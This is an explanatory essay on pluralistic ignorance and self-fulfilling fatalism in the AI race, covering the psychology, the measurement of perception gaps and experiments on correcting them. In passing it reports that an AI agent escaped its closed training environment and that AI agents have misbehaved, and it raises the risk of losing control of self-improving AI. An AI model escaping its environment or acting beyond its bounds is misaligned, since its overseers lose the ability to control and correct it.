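# Pluralistic ignorance and self-fulfilling fatalism about the AI race

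## The AI race and the argument about hidden agreement

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Some people believe it helps explain why companies and governments keep competing to build more powerful artificial intelligence. In their view, many employees of AI companies and many policymakers would privately like development to go slower but wrongly think few others agree, and they carry on partly because they believe the race can't be stopped. This belief is an example of self-fulfilling fatalism, since acting on it helps keep the race going.

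If this view is right, part of the remedy is easy, because it only requires finding out what the people in question think and telling all of them the results. If it is wrong, the effort would correct a mistake that hardly anyone is making, and the race would go on as before.

### Who is racing

The AI race is a competition among companies and countries to build more capable AI first, in which each fears what it would lose by slowing alone. The most important companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta competes with them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to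 twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a company can lose its place by postponing one training run.

Part of what labs are racing to build is AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The essay's main subject is recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. A lab that got there first might see a small lead grow quickly, but it might also lose control of what it had built, so the prospect gives people reason both to hurry and to be afraid.

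### What "slower" could mean

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, and people use the word for very different amounts of limiting.

The mildest version is to build the ability to slow down but leave it unused for now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government for help with this in July 2026. Anthropic had similarly said in its June essay that it wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, and that it expected to join one if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

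A modest slowdown goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that they have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to check. He added that this does not mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly holds that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is an example of a modest slowdown. A proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made in November 2026 roughly fits this category too. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to pass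 each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They did not say what the first limit should be or who would check.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, proposes that AI labs pause if tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A person can agree with that and still see no reason to pause today.

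The furthest-reaching proposal is a full pause, soon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group would stop AI research and development as early as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. It would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also says there that AI development needs to slow down.

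So Amodei and Lifland both want a slower pace, but they disagree about nearly everything that would follow from it. Most lab staff could easily want what the July request asks for but not Lifland's pause. Any comparison between what people want and what they think others want therefore has to use the same meaning of "slower" for both.

### Why slowing alone looks like losing

If one lab slows down by itself, its rivals keep training, take its customers and perhaps its researchers, and reach the next model first. The lab bears all of that loss, but the danger it hoped to reduce shrinks only a little because the others are still building. Anthropic argued in its June essay that one lab could pause tomorrow, but this would mostly change who is in front. OpenAI did stop training and testing its most capable models for a time in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment.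 Constantin reports that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation with the standard term for one in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Strictly, the term fits only if a lab would still race when it was sure its rivals had stopped.

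Governments reason in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying "We can't pause." He argued that the Chinese would not pause, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Leavy (2026) makes the same objection in the title of an opinion piece, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

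Promises do not remove the difficulty, because a rival may break them in secret. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. A lab might therefore want a joint slowdown, believe that its rivals want one too, and still be afraid to slow down first.

### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about colleagues

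A first-order belief is what a person thinks about an issue, for example that AI development should go slower. A second-order belief is what that person thinks other people think about it. Either belief can be accurate while the other is badly wrong.

In a hypothetical lab of ten researchers, eight want a slower pace, but each of the ten thinks only three do. One of the eight counts herself among the three, so she believes she has two allies and seven colleagues who would rather press on. She expects that raising the subject would irritate most of her colleagues and change nothing, so she keeps quiet. The other seven who want a slower pace keep quiet for the same reason.

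Their silence then reinforces the guess that led to it. Each of them hears nobody object and assumes the others are content, even though she is silent and not content herself. Nobody has lied, but all ten people are wrong about what the others think. This would be true even if the eight were entirely wrong about the dangers of AI.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to the real race, the argument about hidden agreement runs as follows.

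1. Private concern about racing is widespread among lab staff and policymakers.
2. They underestimate how widely others share it.
3. This mistake, and not incentives alone, keeps them from acting.
4. It is possible to make the concern common knowledge: something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.
5. Once the concern is common knowledge, they can coordinate on a slower pace.

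On this argument, revealing the agreement would slow the race only if all five premises hold. Someone could accept premises 1 and 2 but deny premise 3, because people may be wrong about their colleagues without this affecting what they do. The premises also require different kinds of evidence, and much of what people cite for the whole argument is relevant only to premise 1.

The best evidence on whether concern is widespread (premise 1) would be anonymous surveys of separate random samples of lab staff and policymakers, with questions that specify the kind of slowing. Press reports are a weaker substitute. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described employees' doubts that their companies could safely release their newest models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while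 others wanted the companies to stop training new models. This reporting helps show the range of opinion inside the labs, but not how common each view is, because people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of a workforce of thousands.

Some people at AI labs and in government have voiced their concern publicly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%; Axios quotes them both. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of several state AI laws called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents alarming.

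Public statements can also overstate private concern. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June essay came soon after its reported filing to go public. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while their lobbyists work for the opposite.

Surveys that ask people only for their own views on AI cannot show whether they underestimate their colleagues' support (premise 2). To test that, a researcher has to ask the same group what they want and how many of the others they think want it, then compare the average guess with the true share. Without such a comparison, there are only anecdotes of surprise. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took the July signatures as strong evidence of more support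 than people had thought. But thezvi was writing from outside the labs, and a commentator's surprise is a poor guide to what the staff believed about one another.

An experiment could test whether the mistake matters (premise 3). Some staff would be told the true figure while the rest kept their guesses, to see whether the first group speaks up or acts more often. A rougher test is to look at people who already know that others agree with them. Altman and Amodei have both publicly called for pacing, so neither can think he is alone. If their companies keep racing anyway, the reason cannot be ignorance of each other's stated views, though each might still doubt that the other means it. Fatalism needs a separate question, because a researcher could know that eight colleagues agree with her and still think the race unstoppable.

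Premise 4 concerns publicity. Suppose a pollster privately told each of the ten researchers that eight of them want a slower pace. None would know that the others had received the same message, so each might expect the others to keep treating the view as fringe. If the pollster read the count aloud with all ten present, each would know that the others had heard it too. The relevant evidence therefore comes from past and present attempts to make hidden opinion public, and it should show whether the people who held the view came forward and whether everyone could see that everyone else had noticed.

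Coordination (premise 5) extends the argument beyond a single group of colleagues, whose agreement does not amount to agreement among companies, still less between Washington and Beijing. Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped, with rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex process of arms control. Even friendly companies may face legal obstacles, since Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. The relevant evidence comes from arms control treaties, competition law and the technology for monitoring computing facilities, and opinion surveys add very little.

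### Two rival explanations

One rival explanation is that people race because they profit from it. In September 2026, Martin argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, however alarmed its leaders sounded. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Suppose again that eight of the ten researchers want a slower pace, but this time each of them guesses that number correctly. They still say nothing, because a rival lab would take the lead and they would have given up their bonuses without improving safety. Telling them the count would give them no new information.

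The other rival explanation is that they do not share the concern. Perhaps three of the ten want a slower pace, everyone correctly guesses three, and the room is quiet because most people are content. There are serious reasons to be content. Improve the News Foundation summarises the sceptics' case, which is that the argument for a pause rests on many premises that experience with real systems has already refuted, and that a pause would itself be dangerous because developing defences against misuse takes hands-on practice. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman defend competition on its merits, arguing that it produces progress and choice and protects against concentrated power.

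The silence of lab staff looks the same to outsiders under all three explanations, so it cannot by itself support one over the others.

Many people in the real race are harder to place than the ten researchers, because they are worried about AI but also want to keep building it. Amodei, for example, has written about AI's dangers for years, but he also thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that careful developers can make it safe. Someone with those views does not secretly support a pause, however frightened they are, though they might support something milder. A survey that measured only worry would wrongly count them as a supporter of a pause.

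## What pluralistic ignorance is and what resembles it

People in some quiet labs may be wrong about one another, while those in others may be careful, ambitious or content. Distinguishing these cases requires a stricter definition of pluralistic ignorance. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, requires that members of a group systematically misjudge their peers and are confident in their mistake rather than merely unsure.

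"Systematically" means that most of the errors run in the same direction, so the average guess is far from the truth. If only one researcher in ten misjudges her colleagues, the group as a whole is not mistaken. If half guess too high and half too low, their errors cancel out. The perception gap measures how far the average guess is from the truth. It is the share of a group that holds a view minus the average share its members guess. In the hypothetical lab of ten, eight researchers want a slower pace and everyone guesses three, so the gap is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. If three wanted a slower pace and everyone guessed eight, the gap would be −50 points. That would also be pluralistic ignorance, but revealing the truth would then discourage the people who want to slow down.

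Many psychologists define pluralistic ignorance more narrowly. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) quotes Miller and McFarland's definition, in which people believe their private attitudes differ from others' even though they all behave identically in public. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) similarly describes people who assume their own views are unpopular when many others share them. The argument about the AI race depends on this narrower kind because it is about worried people who think they are nearly alone.

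### From fraternities to student drinking

The psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and the term "pluralistic ignorance" followed in a 1931 book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students for his dissertation at Syracuse University. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. They wrongly believed that most of their fraternity objected. Miller points out that their votes would not be puzzling if this belief had been correct, since speaking up would have exposed them to the disapproval of most of their fraternity.

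In 1932 Schanck published a study of a small community under the pseudonym Elm Hollow. Its Baptist church had great influence, and people rarely contradicted one of the church's leaders, "Mrs. Salt", who was outspoken in her conservative views, in public. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) reports that when Schanck interviewed church members, they thought the others' private views were much closer to Mrs. Salt's than to their own. Katz and Schanck later described such cases as ones in which "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

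O'Gorman applied the idea to a whole population in 1975, and found that white Americans overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Only a minority of Americans favoured strict segregation, but people often guessed that at least twice as many did. Both supporters and opponents of segregation overestimated its support. Miller describes white Americans who went along with segregation after they had stopped believing in it, because they thought their white peers still did. That is plausible, but a survey of people's opinions and their guesses about others' opinions can show only that they were mistaken, not how much the mistake helped keep segregation in place.

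Americans still make errors of this kind. JBHE's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country's Overall Support for Diversity* (2025), an article in a higher education journal, reports on University of Wisconsin-Madison research in which participants rated their agreement with 15 pro-diversity statements and guessed how the American population would respond. Actual support averaged about 82%, but participants guessed about 55% on average.

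The best-known work on pluralistic ignorance is a set of four studies of drinking at Princeton University, which Prentice and Miller published in 1993. In the first, they asked students how comfortable they were with drinking habits at Princeton, and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate was. The students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average undergraduate. If they were a representative sample, they must have misjudged the average undergraduate, whose comfort is just the average of their own ratings. They also thought other students' views were more alike than they actually were.

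The first study's result might have arisen simply because "the average student" is a vague figure, or because everyone answered the question about other people second. Wardwell explains that the second study therefore varied the order of the questions and asked about friends. Students still thought they were less comfortable than others.

The third study followed second-year students from September to December. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, but the women's did not. So pluralistic ignorance can partly disappear in an unwelcome way, when people adopt the view they wrongly attributed to the majority and thereby make it the majority view.

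The fourth study concerned a new campus ban on beer kegs. Students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt that their views differed from the average student's were less willing to collect signatures or spend time on a protest, and expected to attend fewer reunions. Expecting no support doesn't easily explain their reluctance to protest, since they believed that others opposed the ban more strongly than they did. Perhaps feeling different is discouraging in itself. But the result is a correlation, and students who already felt detached from Princeton may have been quicker to think of themselves as unusual.

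Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, describe an earlier, simpler comparison by Perkins and Berkowitz. Almost two thirds of the students surveyed chose a moderate statement as their own view of drinking, and fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements. Yet over 60% chose one of those two as the general campus attitude.

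### How people misread one another

People know why they behave as they do, but they have to guess why others do. Miller and McFarland tested the effect of this by giving participants a text that was almost impossible to understand. Each participant read it alone, after the experimenter had said that anyone with really serious problems could come and find her. Participants guessed that 37% of the others would ask for help, but nobody did.

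In a second experiment, people read the text in groups of three to eight, and the experimenter told only some groups that they could ask for help. Again nobody asked. But people in the groups that had been told rated their own understanding, relative to that of the other members, significantly lower than people in the remaining groups did. They seem to have taken the others' silence as a sign of understanding, while knowing that their own came from embarrassment. A third experiment, which Wardwell also describes, helps explain why. Students rated themselves as more socially inhibited than the average student, so they would naturally think that shyness explained their own behaviour better than other people's.

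People also tend to overestimate how much their feelings show. Miller applies this to bystanders in an emergency, each of whom tries to look calm, believes she looks more alarmed than the others, and concludes that they are less worried than she is. Similarly, a researcher who asks one mildly sceptical question in a meeting may think she has made her fears obvious and, when nobody follows it up, decide that nobody shares them.

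In a large organisation, people may misjudge what their colleagues think without misreading anyone, because they hear from an unrepresentative sample of them. In studies of prisons, guards thought their fellow guards were less sympathetic to inmates than they themselves were, partly because the most hardline guards tended to appoint themselves spokesmen. A loud minority can mislead people in either direction. At Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, students overestimated how liberal their peers were. If safety researchers did most of the talking at an AI lab, its staff might likewise overestimate how many of their colleagues want to slow down.

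There is no general way yet to predict where pluralistic ignorance will occur. Miller says that researchers have mostly stumbled on it, and that people in the aggregate are usually very good at estimating how common a belief is. It is therefore sensible to assume that the staff of any lab know roughly what their colleagues think, until someone measures this and finds otherwise.

### Neighbouring ideas

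Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misstating one's preferences in public because of social pressure. Pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, is people being mistaken about what others think. Falsification often causes pluralistic ignorance, but either can exist without the other.

Preference falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance. Everyone at a dictator's rally may cheer a man they hate because the police are watching, while knowing that their neighbours hate him too. Climate change may be an example of the reverse. People around the world underestimate others' concern about it, and Miller attributes this partly to the media attention that climate change deniers get. People could make this mistake even if everyone answered honestly when asked.

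The ten silent researchers are a borderline case of preference falsification. They don't meet Kuran's definition, because they have said nothing false. But *Social proof, preference falsification, pluralistic ignorance, and information cascade*, a short glossary, applies the term to people who suppress an opinion because they think it contradicts the majority's, which would include the researchers who want a slower pace.

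Some people not only hide a view but also attack others who express it. In experiments with a wine tasting and an academic text, Willer and colleagues found that participants who had gone along with a group because of social pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. In a third experiment, such criticism made the critic's own support for the norm look genuine. An employee who mocks a colleague's fears about AI might therefore be hiding his own. Willer and colleagues argue that a norm which rests only on mistaken beliefs can collapse quickly once people learn the truth, but can be surprisingly stable if people punish one another for breaking it.

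Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence is a process in which a vocal minority appears to be the majority, members of the real majority fall silent for fear of isolation, and their silence strengthens that impression. This process can produce pluralistic ignorance. But fear of isolation can also silence people who really are in the minority, and then everyone may be right about what most people think.

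The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how much others are like oneself. A group can show both this and pluralistic ignorance, though they sound like opposites, because false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about the group, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the true average and the average guess. Suppose the eight researchers who want a slower pace each guess that four people do, and the two who don't want it each guess that two do. Those who hold the view give the higher guess, so there is false consensus. The average guess is 3.6, so there is also a perception gap of 44 points. Now suppose that only five want a slower pace and each of them guesses seven, while the other five each guess three. There is false consensus again, but the average guess is five, which is correct, so there is no pluralistic ignorance.

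Herd behaviour begins with doubt about the facts. An engineer who can't tell how dangerous a model is may reason that so many clever colleagues wouldn't be building it if it were unsafe, while they reason the same way about her. She adopts what she takes to be their opinion and isn't hiding one of her own. In pluralistic ignorance, people do have their own opinion, but they suppress it to win approval.

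Finally, there is plain disagreement. A worried researcher who believes that most of her colleagues don't share her worry may simply be right.

### Four employees

Asha, Ben, Carlos and Dana work at an imaginary lab where most of the staff are worried about the pace of AI development. None of the four has ever objected to it. Asha is worried and thinks she is alone. Ben is worried and knows that most of his colleagues are too, but he expects none of them to act. Carlos is worried but wants his own lab to win. Dana is not worried.

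Only Asha fits the narrower definition. A lab staffed mostly by people like her would have the kind of pluralistic ignorance that the argument about the AI race requires.

Learning the true figure would correct Asha's mistake if she believed it, though Miller notes that people who receive such information rarely adjust their guesses all the way. She might also believe it and still keep quiet. Fewer colleagues would disapprove of her than she had feared, but it could still be likely that at least one would, possibly her manager. Miller makes the same point about white parents in the 1950s. Even if they had learned that most other white parents accepted their children playing with Black children, a few disapproving neighbours might have deterred them. The strictness of a group's norms may also matter. Gavrilets and colleagues, who modelled how such misperceptions change over time, recommend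 sharing accurate information in "loose" cultures, those with flexible norms.

Ben already knows the figure. He doubts that anyone will act, and another survey of opinions would not settle that. He could be mistaken, since many of his colleagues might be willing to act if enough others did, and might be waiting as he is. He would then have misjudged what they would do, even though he knows what they think. Correcting that mistake would take evidence of commitment, such as a conditional pledge, a promise to act that binds only if enough others make the same promise. If he is right that they won't act, no further information about their opinions will help.

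Carlos may not be mistaken about anything. Like Amodei, he fears AI but trusts a careful developer to make it safe. Learning that most of his colleagues are worried gives him no reason to stop. Learning that a rival's staff are worried could even encourage him, if he expected the rival to slow down and let his lab lead. He would be more likely to change his mind if he learned that the rivals would have to stop too, or came to believe that his lab was no more careful than they were.

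Dana is silent too, but she isn't worried. She might badly underestimate how many of her colleagues are, which would add to the perception gap in a survey, but correcting her guess would not reveal another supporter of a slower pace. If she respects her colleagues' judgement, the true figure might make her reconsider her view of AI. She would also learn that she is in the minority, and might then become afraid to say what she thinks.

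## Measuring the gap and testing whether correcting it changes behaviour

To find out whether a lab's staff are mostly like Asha, who is worried but thinks she is alone, researchers ask each person for her own view, then ask what share of a named group holds it. The perception gap is the difference between the share who hold the view and the share people estimate.

In IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*, interviewers asked close to 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many of 100 other respondents in their country would. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) reports that 69% were willing, while the average guess was 43%, a gap of 26 points. Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country. Researchers have asked similar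 paired questions of politicians and, in the NLP Community Metasurvey, of AI researchers.

### Getting the two questions right

Researchers have to measure the views of the same group that they ask people to guess about. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, asked people in 11 countries to guess what their fellow citizens believed, and took the true figures from a YouGov poll from two years earlier. In China, India, Indonesia and Thailand, that poll represented only adults who were online, so some of the gap in those countries could be a difference between the views of citizens and those of internet users.

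How well people know the group also matters. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, predicts smaller gaps among working teachers than among students, because teachers hear what their colleagues think. Similarly, AI lab staff may be good at guessing what their own team thinks, less good for the rest of the company, and bad for a rival company. A survey that asked only about "colleagues" would mix the team with the rest of the company and leave out rivals, the group that matters most for a race.

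The direction of the gap can depend on how the view is worded. Geiger and colleagues found that people in China overestimated by 17 points how many of their compatriots thought humans were mainly responsible for climate change, but underestimated by 29 points how many thought humans were partly responsible. A survey about "slowing AI" could hide a similar pattern if it combined support for a full pause with support for a modest slowdown.

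Paying people for accurate guesses discourages careless answers and answers meant to make a point, but it doesn't give people information they lack. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) offered American participants a $1 bonus if their guess on a randomly chosen question came within three points of the truth.

Anonymity helps researchers measure the share of people who actually hold a view, from which they subtract the share people guess. If people exaggerate their concern for the climate to look good, the measured share is too high and researchers will find a gap that doesn't exist. Andre and colleagues therefore kept the survey anonymous and asked how many people had *said* they held a view, so that a good guess would allow for any exaggeration. They also asked participants to guess how much others had given in a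 decision involving real money, and again the guesses were too low. Employees at an AI lab might exaggerate their worries to seem responsible, or hide them in case their employer traced the answers.

People who decline to answer can create a gap too. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 staff reply to a survey, and 240 of them (80%) want a slower pace. If only half of the other 700 agree, the true share is (240 + 350) / 1,000 = 59%. An employee who guessed 60% would be off by only one point, but her guess would look 20 points too low compared with the survey result.

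Some people have no idea what their colleagues think and will write 50% if they have to give a number. Miller's definition requires a confident mistake, so these guesses don't count. Researchers can identify them by asking people how sure they are.

### The pull towards the middle

The main objection to these studies is that people make the same kind of error about nearly everything. When they are unsure of a percentage, they guess closer to the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. YouGov found, for instance, that Americans on average put the transgender share of adults at 21%, when it is about 0.6%. People would therefore underestimate a large majority in favour of slowing AI even if they had no special misconception about AI researchers.

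Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, describe this pull with a simple model. In the model, people think of a proportion as odds, on a logarithmic scale, and then take a weighted average of the true figure and their prior expectation of what proportions are usually like:

ln(g / (1 − g)) = w × ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − w) × ln(q / (1 − q))

Here *p* is the true share, *q* is the prior expectation, *g* is the guess, and *w* is the weight on the truth, between 0 and 1.

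Suppose 80% of a lab's staff want a slower pace, the prior expectation is 50%, and the weight is 0.5. The true odds are 80 to 20, or 4, with a natural logarithm of about 1.39. The prior odds are 1, with a logarithm of 0. The guess therefore has log-odds of 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1, which is about 67%. A survey would find a gap of 13 points even though no one had misread a colleague.

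This pull can be reasonable. If a researcher has discussed the subject with four colleagues and all four were worried, she should suspect that they are unusual. Her estimate of how common worry is should fall somewhere between what she heard and what she would have expected beforehand.

Landy and colleagues tested the model on a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated figures for their own country, such as the share of immigrants or of Christians. The guesses typically missed the true figures by 17 percentage points, but missed the model's predictions for a perfectly informed person by 6. The researchers had fitted the model to these same guesses, which makes it look slightly more accurate than it is, but they used one curve for all 98 items. People in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants, sometimes eightfold. In most countries, though, their guesses were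 lower than the model predicted for a group of that size, so the adjustment reversed the apparent bias.

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. People made the same errors when guessing how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine, and social pressure or biased media can't easily explain those errors.

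This pull towards the middle is probably not the only cause of such errors. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) point to experiments in which 45% of the faces shown to participants were Black, but the average estimate was above 50%. A pull towards the middle alone should have kept the estimate below 50%. They argue that minorities attract attention, so people remember seeing more of them. If that also applies to opinions, a few conspicuous enthusiasts for racing could look like a majority.

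### What a study has to show

A perception gap alone is therefore weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if the average guess falls on the wrong side of 50%, because a pull towards 50% cannot turn a majority into a minority. Researchers can also ask the same people to guess how common neutral traits are, choosing traits about as common as the opinion being studied. If 80% of a lab's staff want a slower pace and 80% own a bicycle, but their colleagues guess 40% for the slower pace and 67% for bicycles, then something besides the pull towards 50% is affecting the guess about pace.

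If everyone must be either for or against something, underestimating the share on one side means overestimating the share on the other by the same amount, so the overestimate isn't extra evidence.

The table applies the formula to some of the climate results, again with a weight of 0.5 and a prior of 50%. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the right ones for these questions.

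| Group and view | True share | Average guess | Guess the formula predicts | Gap left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults: people should try to fight global warming | 79% | 61% | 66% | 5 points |
| 125 countries: willing to give 1% of income | 69% | 43% | 60% | 17 points |
| Brazil: humans cause climate change, mainly or partly | 88% | 67% | 73% | 6 points |
| Indonesia: the same view | 71% | 64% | 61% | −3 points |

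Most of the American gap could come from people's ordinary tendency to guess towards the middle, and a weight of about a third would account for all of it. Indonesians guessed slightly more accurately than the formula predicts. The 125-country result is harder to explain this way, because with a weight of 0.5 the formula gives a guess of 43% only if people's prior expectation is about 20%. Someone who expects only a fifth of people to give up 1% of their income already has a low opinion of others, which is close to what the researchers were trying to show.

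In 2022, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found an even clearer case in a survey of more than 6,000 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies or were concerned about climate change, but respondents guessed on average that only a minority did, 37% to 43%. The formula would predict guesses of 58% to 67%.

The argument about the AI race depends heavily on whether people's guesses fall above or below 50%. A researcher who thinks that 67% of her colleagues want a slower pace, when 80% do, is wrong but still knows she is in the majority. If she keeps quiet, it is probably for some reason other than feeling outnumbered. The researchers in the hypothetical lab who guessed three out of ten think they are in the minority, and the formula with a prior of 50% cannot produce their guess.

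### Two experiments that changed behaviour

If people behave differently after learning the true figure, they probably hadn't known it. An experiment can therefore partly answer the objection about guesses, and it also tests whether the mistake had been holding people back.

Andre and colleagues first surveyed 2,000 American adults to measure how many Americans try to fight global warming and how many think people should. They then ran an experiment in which 6,000 more adults guessed both figures. After the guesses, the researchers told one group that 62% try, told another that 79% think people should, and told a control group nothing. Each participant then divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decisions of 25 people chosen at random.

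Learning that 62% try to fight global warming raised the average donation by $12, or 4.7%. Learning that 79% think people should raised it by $16, or 6.3%. Both groups also became more supportive of climate policies. Participants in such experiments may do what they think the researchers want. Andre and colleagues reduced this risk by using real money and by presenting the true figure as feedback on whether a participant's guess had earned a bonus. The increase in donations came mainly from people who had guessed too low, as we would expect if the information itself caused it.

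But the effect was strongest among people who were sceptical about climate change, whereas the argument about the AI race is about people who already hold the majority view and hide it. A sceptic who gives more after learning that she is in the minority is more like Dana, the unworried employee who might reconsider out of respect for her colleagues' judgement, than like Asha. Donating in an anonymous survey also takes no courage, so the experiment cannot show whether people would speak up in front of a disapproving colleague.

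Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott came closer to testing that in a study published in 2020. They brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same neighbourhoods. Husbands in Saudi Arabia typically made the final decision on whether their wives worked. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

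The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 23% of the uninformed men chose the job service, compared with 32% of the informed men. When the researchers contacted the men again three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. The informed men's wives were also slightly more likely to be employed, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

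This is the best evidence that correcting a belief about other people can change what someone does months later. Some of the men's underestimation may have come from the ordinary pull of estimates towards the middle, since the formula would turn a true figure of 87% into an estimate of 72%. But if the men had known the truth and only expressed it badly, hearing the true figure should have made little difference.

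It probably helped that the men were guessing about people in the same room, many of them neighbours whose disapproval they might have feared. It probably also helped that each man could decide to sign up his wife without needing any other husband to do the same.

Group discussion may work as well as a statistic. Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned new students to discuss either how students misread one another's comfort with alcohol or how to make responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students in the first group reported drinking less than those in the second. They had also heard their classmates take part, so each knew the others had received the same message.

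### Experiments that found little or nothing

Larger and more international experiments have been less encouraging. Geiger and colleagues told some of their 3,653 participants the true share of their compatriots who thought humans were causing climate change. The message made participants who shared that belief slightly more willing to express their opinion to strangers, but the effect was about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the researchers could not rule out that there was no effect. The message did not make people more willing to change how they lived, more supportive of government action, or more confident that their country could help prevent the harm.

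One possible explanation is that people ignored the message, which the researchers tested with a separate sample of 219 Brazilians. Those who had seen the true figure of 88% later put it at 73% on average, compared with 64% in the control group. The message therefore raised their guesses, but they were still well below the true figure. They may have doubted it. But the formula also gives 73% for someone who knows that the truth is 88%, so some may have believed the figure and still shifted their answer towards the middle.

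Geiger and colleagues suggest that another reason earlier studies looked more promising is that many of them used invented figures. Researchers who invent a figure can choose an impressively large majority, whereas an AI lab that surveyed its own staff would have to report whatever it found.

The biggest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 messages among 59,440 people in 63 countries. For the message about pluralistic ignorance, participants guessed how many people in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then learned the true figure. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate message on social media. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from pages that each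 contained 60. None of the 11 messages increased tree planting.

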